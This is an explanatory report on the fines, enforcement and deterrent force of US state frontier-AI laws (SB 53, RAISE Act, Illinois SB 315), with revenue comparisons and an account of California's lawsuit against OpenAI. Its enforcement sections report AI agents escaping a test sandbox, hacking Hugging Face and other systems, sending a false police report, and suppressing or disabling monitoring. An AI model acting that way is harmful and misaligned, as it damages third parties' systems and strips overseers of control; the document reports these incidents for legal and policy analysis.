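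One promised change seems to have been left out of the enacted amendment. According to Hochul's approval message, if an unaffiliated company had modified a developer's model, the developer's incident report could describe the limits of what it knew. Berman and Oberfield saw this as an important way for companies to reduce their liability. The amendment's reporting section does not contain that provision, although nothing in it stops a company from saying what it does not know.

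### How each side described the result

Hochul called the law "strong and sensible" and contrasted it with Washington's inaction. She wrote on X that the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI" and that she does.

Gounardes told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". That description fits the law's fines and reporting deadline, but not its whistleblower protections. Bores claimed more narrowly that the deal had shown SB 53 to be a first step and "not the ceiling on AI safety". He also said the sponsors had defeated last-minute attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill.

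City & State described New York's law as "watered down" but credited lawmakers with some wins. Berman and Oberfield called the financial stakes "modest" and concluded that the law did not go substantively further than California's.

Fortune (2026) reported that the super PAC Leading the Future opposed the original proposal and accepted the amended version, but kept campaigning against Bores, the law's sponsor. According to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, the super PAC spent roughly $8 million against him, more than the law's combined maximum fines for a first violation and two later ones.

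Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, as Axios noted in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), so the result does not show that voters rejected it. Lasher had other help, including $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, NOTUS reported.

### A new attempt to raise the fines

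By November 2026, before the RAISE Act had taken effect, New York lawmakers were proposing a tougher version, which they call RAISE Act 2.0. It would set fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. Over ten days, fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, the same maximums that the legislature gave up in December 2025, and longer violations could exceed them.

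The proposal also weakens any argument that the current law already counts each day as a separate violation, since lawmakers would have less reason to add daily fines if the law already did this. Courts usually give little weight to later bills when interpreting an existing law, but a company's lawyers would still cite the proposal.

The proposal would also restore ideas that New York dropped in 2025. It would cover developers that spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, so a company with little revenue could again owe a fine. It would require yearly outside safety audits, and StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reported that the state would license the auditors. A senior officer would have to certify the company's filings, and the bill could limit the computing resources that AI companies use.

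## Have the penalties been used yet?

California does not appear to have sought or collected any penalties under SB 53 by mid-November 2026, ten and a half months after the act took effect. A secret penalty is unlikely, because the attorney general can recover one only by suing, and a lawsuit leaves a public record. New York cannot seek its million-dollar penalties until the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

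California has had two obvious opportunities to seek penalties under SB 53, both involving OpenAI. In February 2026, an advocacy group accused the company of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. In July, OpenAI's test models attacked Hugging Face, and in November the attorney general sued over the attack under older, more general laws.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

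The February accusation came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released five weeks after SB 53 took effect.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, ranks models by how dangerous their capabilities are. Fortune (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity. Models in that category need extra safeguards. The Midas Project argued that these included protections against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developer or works against it, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those protections.

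OpenAI mainly argued that the framework required those protections only for models that combined high cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in this model, but it conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project thought the wording was clear. It also doubted that OpenAI could rule out long-range autonomy, because the company had no direct test for it and relied on substitutes. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53."

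The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws and could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not publicly brought a case over the release.

If the attorney general sued, OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that it had misread its own framework in good faith, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers only misleading statements. It would have to persuade a judge that the framework never promised these safeguards for a model like this one. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the state could ask for the same treatment here, since a company could otherwise benefit from vague drafting. OpenAI would respond that courts traditionally read penalty laws narrowly. No court has yet decided how to interpret a frontier AI framework.

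The state would also have to deal with OpenAI's finding on autonomy. If the framework leaves that judgment to the company's experts, the state might have to show that they had no reasonable basis for it, not just that they were wrong. A separate claim that OpenAI misled the public would be even harder to prove, because the company explained its reading in the model's system card.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute cheaply by amending its framework to clarify the condition before the release.

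The attorney general may have only until early February 2027 to seek a penalty under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex. California's Code of Civil Procedure generally gives the state one year to sue for a penalty created by statute, and SB 53 does not set a different limit. The February date assumes the year began when the model was released. The state could argue that the year began later, when the state learned the relevant facts, or that the violation continued for as long as OpenAI offered the model without the safeguards. The limit under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) is four years.

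### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI announced on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability.

The California Attorney General's Office gives a much more critical account in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) took part in a coordinated attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had deliberately removed or omitted safeguards while testing the models. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that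 agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, wrote that Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days and that none of the incidents triggered California's law. OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, became the first major laboratory to ask for changes to it. It wanted monitoring during training and stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development. Pho reported that Senator Wiener blamed the governor's choice of a narrower law over SB 1047.

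The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which nonprofits ask a court to freeze AI development, lists several incidents that have come to light since. The nonprofits allege that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Their sources attribute the last two incidents to Anthropic's models. As described, none of the four injured anyone or caused losses near $1 billion, so a company that didn't report them would probably owe no SB 53 penalty.

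### The investigation and the lawsuit

In September 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The same month, he and a bipartisan group of other attorneys general wrote to Congress asking it to regulate large AI models. He served OpenAI with a subpoena in October. The Los Angeles Times dates the subpoena to September, but his office announced it the day after serving it and said the investigation had begun "last month".

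In that announcement, the office described a wider inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California law. It also said it was ready to enforce two laws once they took effect, one on companion chatbots and children and the other on toys with chatbots. It did not name SB 53, which was already in force.

Other states also jointly demanded information about the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The office says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, whereas California describes a model still in testing. The difference would matter under SB 53, because a developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to a third party.

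Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 parties the state may name later. No court has ruled on any of the state's allegations.

The first claim is unfair competition. The state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, and that it let its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. IBTimes UK reports that the agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack.

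The second claim is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river. The state says unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and anyone who uses the internet, and that this danger outweighs the testing's value to society. OpenAI could respond that the testing hasn't harmed most Californians. The state's best answer may be that the incidents were frequent. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. But the company reported those cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

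Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models by requiring monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to return money obtained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct (disgorgement). It is asking for a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

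The total of those penalties would depend on how a court counted violations. If it found one violation for each of 80 incidents and penalized both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single SB 53 violation. But courts can count misleading statements by how many times a company made them or how many people they reached. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had calculated the penalties at $1,250 for each of many thousands of communications. A judge would still have to keep the total reasonable.

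### Does the lawsuit use SB 53 at all?

The state is almost certainly not seeking an SB 53 penalty. The complaint's title page cites only the UCL and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. A claim for an SB 53 penalty would normally cite section 22757.15, and the state would have asked for up to $1 million per violation.

It is less certain whether the state cites SB 53 in support of its claims. The UCL bans "unlawful" practices, so the state could cite a breach of SB 53 as one of the unlawful acts without listing the statute on the title page. The public accounts give little sign that it did. The Associated Press, NPR and the Los Angeles Times do not mention SB 53 in their reports on the case, and the Los Angeles Times describes the alleged practices as "unfair" or "fraudulent". A breach of California's criminal law against unauthorized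 computer access would be a more obvious unlawful act to cite in a hacking case.

Several of the state's allegations nevertheless resemble the failures that SB 53 penalizes.

| Allegation | Closest SB 53 violation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI misled the public about how safely it tested models | Misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Ordinary hacking may not count as catastrophic risk, and there is a good-faith exception |
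| OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies | Breach of the frontier AI framework | The policies must be part of the published framework |
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Unreported critical safety incident | No reported death or injury, and no billion-dollar loss |
| Agents concealed misbehaviour and disabled monitoring | Unreported critical safety incident | The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

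### Why choose other laws?

Bonta has not publicly explained the choice. The simplest explanation is the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The state had already said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold, so Bonta could hardly fine OpenAI for failing to report it.

However, the definition may cover part of the complaint. According to the Associated Press, Bonta noted that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If that happened during ordinary work, it could fall under the definition's entry on deception, but the state would have to prove that the agents used deception and that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI may also have filed a report on time, which the public might not know because the reports are confidential.

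The definition also doesn't affect breaches of the framework. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. OpenAI's framework should therefore address the kind of conduct the state describes, and a fine for breaking it would not require any injury or reportable incident. Of the four violations, a breach of the framework looks the most likely to lead to a penalty.

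The difficulty of proof could explain why the state did not seek SB 53 penalties. To win a framework case, Bonta would have to identify a specific promise that OpenAI broke, but the complaint's introduction refers only to "internal policies". He would also have to show that OpenAI was a large frontier developer, which should be easy given its revenue and its statement that it complies with SB 53. It may be harder to show that a particular experimental model had passed the computing threshold or posed a catastrophic risk as the act defines it. A UCL claim about misleading statements does not require any of this.

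The evidence so far appears thin. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase for claims a plaintiff has reason to think are true but has not yet proved. It can demand documents and question employees under oath in the lawsuit, so it may later find evidence of a framework breach.

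Another likely reason is that SB 53's penalty clause would not let a judge order OpenAI to change its testing. Nuisance law can also be expensive for defendants. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, though it reduced the number of homes covered. If a judge similarly ordered OpenAI to pay to abate the danger from its tests, the cost could far exceed any plausible SB 53 fine.

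But Bonta could have asked for both an injunction under the UCL and a million-dollar penalty under SB 53 in the same lawsuit. The extra claim would have given OpenAI a reason to challenge SB 53 itself, perhaps as a violation of free speech, and the penalty would have mattered little to the company. A careful lawyer might well leave a new, untested law out of a case that could be won under older ones.

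Bonta can still change his mind, because plaintiffs can often amend a complaint as they learn more. If the one-year limit applies, a penalty for conduct during the July attack would probably have to be part of a case by July 2027.

### How OpenAI has responded

OpenAI accepts that the attack happened and that it needs better safeguards, but disputes that it deserves to be sued. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since July. He cited detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a system for detecting when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

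That is hard to reconcile with the state's claim that the company "thwarted" its investigation. There is some evidence for each side. OpenAI has published a great deal, and the state got its figure of more than 80 incidents from the company. Reuters reported that on 16 September OpenAI also published a policy for disclosing such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of openness "even when significance is uncertain". But companies including OpenAI have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after outside researchers found them. The state's main complaint is that OpenAI won't provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

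The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. SB 53 bars developers from adopting rules or contracts that stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger. Even if the state proved that OpenAI broke this ban, the million-dollar penalty wouldn't apply, because the ban is in the Labor Code and is not one of the four violations the penalty clause covers.

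### Who enforces the law in California?

In November 2025, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce California's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). They would serve his whole office, which must also enforce laws on chatbots, training data and AI-generated media. In January 2026, the office began investigating sexually explicit images that people had made with xAI's model Grok without the subjects' consent.

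The OpenAI complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta. That is as many people as the state's Department of Justice had expected to need to handle incident reports under an earlier version of SB 53, which would have sent the reports there. If the same lawyers also had to investigate another developer for a possible framework breach, they would have less time for OpenAI.

The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, also needs technical staff. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* report, now works at the office. But companies recruit from the same small group of experts. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that another writer of the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now at Anthropic, and that an adviser on it, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Cuéllar also co-led the working group whose recommendations shaped SB 53.

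Staff at the emergency office may be the first to notice a violation because the public couldn't tell, for example, that a summary of internal risks was missing. The attorney general would also need the office's cooperation to bring a penalty case over a late incident report.

California also relies on company insiders. The attorney general's office has publicly asked anyone with information about OpenAI's incidents to come forward, and SB 53's whistleblower protections could cover a safety researcher who does so.

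### New York's preparations

New York has not yet enforced the RAISE Act, but it has been assembling the staff and systems to do so. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, more than seven weeks before the law takes effect.

On 17 November, the day after California sued OpenAI, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit called ASSET to enforce the law against AI companies and asked whistleblowers to come forward. The state will need them because the final law lacks the detailed test records and yearly audits that earlier versions required.

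In New York, only the state's general labour law protects whistleblowers. Many of the people with the most useful evidence work in California, where SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general but does not mention New York's. A San Francisco engineer who contacted ASSET would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute.

DIGIT could find the first violations without inside help. If a large developer is operating in New York on 1 January without registering, the office can start the process of imposing a penalty of $1,000 a day. A missing framework or transparency report would also be easy to spot. The first summaries of internal risk, for the first quarter of 2027, would be due by 30 April under DIGIT's guidance.

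New York's attorney general will probably have longer to sue than California's. New York generally allows three years to sue for penalties created by statute, so a violation in January 2027 could lead to a penalty case in late 2029. That would give ASSET time to build a complicated framework case.

### What could the federal government block?

In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force could argue, for example, that a state law interferes with interstate commerce or conflicts with existing federal rules. Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome and to make states with such laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

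The order particularly threatens laws like SB 53 and RAISE because both acts consist mostly of disclosure duties. Commerce was to look for laws that, among others, make developers disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

However, an executive order cannot cancel a state law. Federal law overrides, or preempts, state law only if Congress passes a statute that does so or an agency makes a valid rule under powers Congress gave it. Without either, the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with an existing federal law. In April 2026, the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI discrimination law, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. That argument would not work against SB 53 or RAISE, because neither deals with discrimination.

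A free-speech challenge would be more serious. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated hate speech, misinformation and other controversial content. The court objected that the law forced companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same by making it explain which catastrophic risks it thinks its products pose.

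California could reply that it is asking for facts about product safety, and courts have long accepted warnings and disclosures of that kind. Release dates and test results fit that description well, but a company's predictions about loss of control fit it less well. A court could strike down one duty and leave the rest, and the attorney general could still seek penalties for violations of those.

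Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI has asked California to widen it, so neither is an obvious candidate to bring a legal challenge. A company that faced a penalty might be more willing to sue, and the Justice Department could sue before any penalty is imposed.

Congress has more power than the task force to block state AI laws but has not used it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. Supporters of preemption then tried to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill, and California Attorney General Bonta joined other attorneys general in opposing it. His office counts three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, all of which he opposed.

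By November 2026, the debate in Congress had shifted towards what a federal law should require. Reuters reported that legislators were still discussing regulation and that some had proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. A federal audit law could add to the state penalties or, if it included a preemption clause, replace them. NPR noted that the White House's agreement with major AI companies is nonbinding, so it can't replace the state penalties.

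The wording of a preemption clause would determine whether pending cases could continue. The 2025 proposal would have barred states from *enforcing* their AI laws, so it could have stopped a penalty case even if the violation predated the ban. It exempted general laws that treat AI like any other technology. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on that kind of law and might have survived, but a claim for an SB 53 penalty probably would not have.

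## How large are the fines next to company revenue and other AI penalties?

California's maximum fine of $1 million equals about ten minutes of OpenAI's revenue at its latest reported pace. New York's $3 million maximum for a later violation equals about half an hour. For a company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 17.5 hours of revenue. Some other laws don't cap total fines at a fixed amount. The European Union can fine AI developers a percentage of their worldwide sales, and California's older consumer laws allow fines of only $2,500 each, but a court can impose many thousands of them.

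### The caps in minutes of revenue

Dividing a fine by a company's annual revenue and multiplying by 525,600, the number of minutes in a year, gives how many minutes the company takes to bring in that much revenue.

OpenAI is privately held and does not publish its accounts, so its revenue figures come from leaks. Its annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*, a Reuters summary of a Wall Street Journal story that cited unnamed sources. Reuters could not verify the figure. Annualized revenue, or run rate, combines active subscriptions with a one-year projection of recent usage, according to Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026), so it differs from the company's actual revenue over the past twelve months.

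At $50 billion in annual revenue, California's $1 million penalty equals 0.002% of a year's revenue ($1 million ÷ $50 billion), or 10.5 of the 525,600 minutes in a year. A figure of $70 billion has also circulated, at which $1 million would equal 7.5 minutes of revenue and $3 million would equal 22.5 minutes. But Infobae, citing Bloomberg, describes $70 billion as the minimum that OpenAI told investors in October to expect by the end of the year. The run rate had not risen in the two months since.

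| Company and revenue figure | Status of the figure | $1 million as a share | $1 million in time | $3 million in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at the threshold, $500 million a year | Hypothetical | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | 52.6 hours |
| OpenAI, $50 billion run rate, November 2026 | Unaudited, unnamed sources | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes | 31.5 minutes |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 × 4, $40 billion | Unaudited, unnamed source | 0.0025% | 13 minutes | 39 minutes |
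| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 × 4, $68 billion | Company figure, presumably unaudited | 0.0015% | 7.7 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Alphabet, about $400 billion in 2025 | Audited annual accounts | 0.00025% | 1.3 minutes | 3.9 minutes |

The quarterly figures come from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times that gives about $17 billion for Anthropic. According to the story, the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the table doesn't reliably show which is bigger. Annualizing OpenAI's $10 billion quarter gives a lower figure than its run rate, probably because sales grew during the quarter and a run rate reflects only the latest part of it.

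Anthropic had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public. Its filing, summarized in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, shows revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. The 2024 and 2025 figures are more reliable because annual accounts in such a filing must be audited, while half-year accounts usually are not.

A fixed cap quickly shrinks relative to the revenue of a fast-growing company. One million dollars was 0.26% of Anthropic's revenue in 2024, when the company would have fallen below the $500 million threshold. It was 0.022% of revenue in 2025 and 0.0015% of annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In under two years, the same fine went from almost a day of revenue to less than eight minutes. SB 1047's formula, based on training costs, would have raised the cap as the company spent more on training.

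The table uses the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, because the revenue test counts affiliates. Alphabet takes in enough revenue to cover a $1 million fine in about 80 seconds. But it spends only part of that revenue on frontier models, so the fine would look larger next to the budget of the laboratory that builds them.

Profit would be a worse yardstick than revenue. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, but *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives a net loss of $80.7 billion in its headline, so most of the net loss must come from outside the company's day-to-day business. Spending on computing is a more useful comparison. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to it over a decade, or at least $50 billion a year on average. California's maximum fine would cover about ten minutes of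 spending at that rate.

### What other laws charge

| Law | Maximum | Unit | Who enforces it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million | Each violation | Attorney general | Missing or deficient document, misleading statement, unreported incident, breach of the company's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Each violation | Attorney general | The same four failures |
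| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | Each violation | Attorney general | The same four, plus no independent audit |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company's turnover | European Commission | Intentional or negligent breach of the rules for general-purpose AI models, or refusal to give the Commission information or access |
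| California Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | $2,500 | Each violation | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
| California False Advertising Law | $2,500 | Each violation | Same | Untrue or misleading advertising |

Illinois has copied New York's penalty amounts. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as RAISE, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also includes New York's separate charge of $1,000 a day for failing to register, which Illinois's emergency management agency can impose after a hearing.

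The fifth trigger, skipping a required audit, is new. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year or face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million if it has broken the act before. The developer must also send the attorney general a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The attorney general receives incident reports directly, while in California and New York they go to another agency first. The Illinois attorney general should therefore find it easier to discover violations, although the maximum penalty for each is no higher than in New York.

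Illinois's duty to publish and follow a framework also starts in 2028, so the state probably cannot fine a company for breaking its framework before then. The duty to publish a transparency report starts earlier, and from January 2027 a single missing report could break all three state laws and cost up to $3 million in total. For a company with previous violations in each state, the total could be up to $7 million ($1 million in California and $3 million in each of the others), or about 74 minutes of OpenAI's revenue at the $50 billion run rate.

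The EU's ceiling is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher. It therefore grows with revenue above €500 million, which is almost the same company size at which the American laws begin to apply. For Alphabet, 3% of $400 billion is $12 billion, or 12,000 times California's cap.

Article 101 bases the maximum fine on turnover from the preceding financial year, so the maximum for a fast-growing company can rise sharply from one year to the next. For Anthropic, it would be about $138 million in 2026 (3% of $4.59 billion) and at least $1 billion in 2027, since the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was already about $33 billion.

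The Commission has to show intent or negligence, which the American penalty clauses do not require. It must also weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. European regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. Under the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, Ireland's regulator fined Meta a record €1.2 billion in 2023, about 1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year. The same share of OpenAI's revenue would be around $500 million at the current run rate.

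### How $1,250 became $302 million

The UCL's maximum penalty is 1/400 of SB 53's, but the attorney general's UCL case against Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants led to a far larger penalty than SB 53 is ever likely to produce.

Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, sold surgical mesh to treat stress urinary incontinence and pelvic organ prolapse in women. California sued in 2016. After a nine-week trial without a jury, the judge found that the company had known about serious long-term risks, including chronic pain, and had omitted or downplayed them in its instructions and marketing.

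The judge counted each "quantifiable" instance in which the company circulated a deceptive message as a separate violation, such as a leaflet packed with a device or a visit to the product website. Many of these messages broke both the UCL and the False Advertising Law, and he could penalize each breach separately. He found 153,351 violations of the UCL and 121,844 of the False Advertising Law, or 275,195 in all, according to the California Court of Appeal's opinion in *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022). He set the penalty at $1,250 per violation, half of what the state had asked for, for a total of $343,993,750.

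The appeal court removed the penalties for spoken marketing during sales visits to doctors, at company-sponsored meals and at health fairs, because the state had no evidence of what the company's representatives had said. An endnote from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) lists the violations the court struck out, which total 33,565. That leaves 241,630 violations and $302,037,500 in penalties. The table below subtracts the struck violations from the trial judge's counts in *People v. Johnson & Johnson*.

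| What the company did | Violations that survived the appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gave doctors printed material that sales staff had ordered | 68,392 | $85.5 million |
| Packed instructions with its devices | 66,343 | $82.9 million |
| Ran a product website (one violation per counted visit, under each law) | 50,850 | $63.6 million |
| Held patient events and sent out press kits and other publicity | 47,629 | $59.5 million |
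| Sent printed material to people who phoned a hotline | 8,305 | $10.4 million |
| Gave lectures and training to doctors | 111 | $0.1 million |
| Total | 241,630 | $302.0 million |

Johnson & Johnson argued that the judge had abused their discretion by counting this way and that the total was unconstitutionally excessive. The appeal court rejected both arguments. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2023, which made the penalty final, according to NAAG's *February Consumer Protection Article of the Month*.

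The trial judge also considered Johnson & Johnson's wealth, noting that the original $344 million penalty was less than 1% of the company's $70.4 billion net worth. The UCL requires courts to consider a defendant's assets and net worth, whereas SB 53 and RAISE mention only the severity of the violation.

The state would have far fewer violations to count in an SB 53 case. A company owes one framework, one transparency report for each new or substantially modified model and, usually, four confidential summaries a year. The state cannot count a missing document once per reader, because nobody received it. An agreement between the parties let California count UCL violations by Johnson & Johnson back to October 2008, but SB 53 probably has a one-year limit, which would keep old violations from accumulating.

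Penalties in California's claim that OpenAI misled the public could grow as they did in the mesh case. If a court found 241,630 UCL violations and fined only one of the two named defendants the full $2,500 for each, the penalty would be $604 million, or 1.2% of OpenAI's run rate. The state would first need records of how many people received each misleading statement. It could also count violations under only one law unless it added a claim under the False Advertising Law.

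### How many violations would it take to reach 1% of revenue?

These are the numbers of violations needed for fines to reach 1% of a year's revenue, on the generous assumptions that a court imposes the maximum for every violation and that New York's $3 million cap applies to every violation after the first.

| Company | 1% of revenue | SB 53 | RAISE | UCL, one defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $500 million | $5 million | 5 | 3 | 2,000 |
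| OpenAI at $50 billion | $500 million | 500 | 168 | 200,000 |
| Anthropic at $68 billion | $680 million | 680 | 228 | 272,000 |
| Alphabet at $400 billion | $4 billion | 4,000 | 1,334 | 1.6 million |

The New York figure for OpenAI is $502 million, from one violation at $1 million and 167 at $3 million. A handful of violations would be enough for the smallest company the fines cover, but it is hard to see how the other companies could commit enough.

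If a developer with OpenAI's revenue run rate published a framework and then ignored the laws for a year, its maximum fines in California, New York and Illinois would total $307 million, or about 0.6% of revenue. This assumes that it released 20 models without a transparency report, broke its framework at each release and sent none of its four quarterly summaries, for a total of 44 violations. The maximum would be $44 million in California and $130 million in New York. Illinois, counting a skipped audit as well, could seek $133 million once all its duties apply in 2028.

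Fines for unreported incidents would also be small next to revenue. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Most of the 80 were probably not reportable under SB 53. Even if all 80 had been reportable and OpenAI had reported none to the state, California's maximum fine would have been $80 million, or 0.16% of the company's revenue run rate.

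Fines could reach 1% of OpenAI's run rate more easily if each day of a continuing failure counted as a new violation, though New York's text makes that reading difficult. One missing document would then be enough after 168 days in New York or 500 days in California. Over a full year, New York could seek $1.09 billion for that document under this reading, about 2.2% of the run rate and close to the EU's ceiling.

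An attorney general might also try to count every visit to a web page with a misleading safety claim as a violation, using the method from the mesh case. The judge in that case counted 29,011 website visits under the UCL alone. At $1 million a visit, that many visits would bring the maximum to $29 billion, more than half of OpenAI's annual run rate. A court would almost certainly reject this approach. SB 53 penalizes a developer that "makes a statement", which suggests one violation per statement, not per reader, and the constitutional limits on excessive fines would be a much greater obstacle to $1 million per page view than they were to $1,250.

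## Would fines of this size deter the largest developers?

The fines are probably large enough to make the biggest developers publish their documents on time. They are probably too small to make a company keep a safety promise that would delay an important release. In that case, the other consequences of getting caught would matter more than the fine, and those are harder to predict.

### The standard model of deterrence

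The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), in which people break a law when they expect to do better by breaking it than by obeying it. A company that cares only about money, and treats a 50% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 million, would compare its gain from a violation with the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it.

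- The violation pays if gain > probability × fine.
- The fine deters the violation if fine > gain ÷ probability.

If a company gains $1 million by breaking a rule and the state punishes one violation in four, the fine must exceed $4 million to deter it.

Becker pointed out that a government can deter violations by raising either the fine or the probability of catching violators, and that raising the fine is cheaper because collecting a larger sum costs almost nothing extra, while catching more violators takes more investigators. California and New York can raise the fine only up to the cap. Even if every violation were caught and fined, a fine capped at $1 million could not by itself deter a violation worth more than that to the developer.

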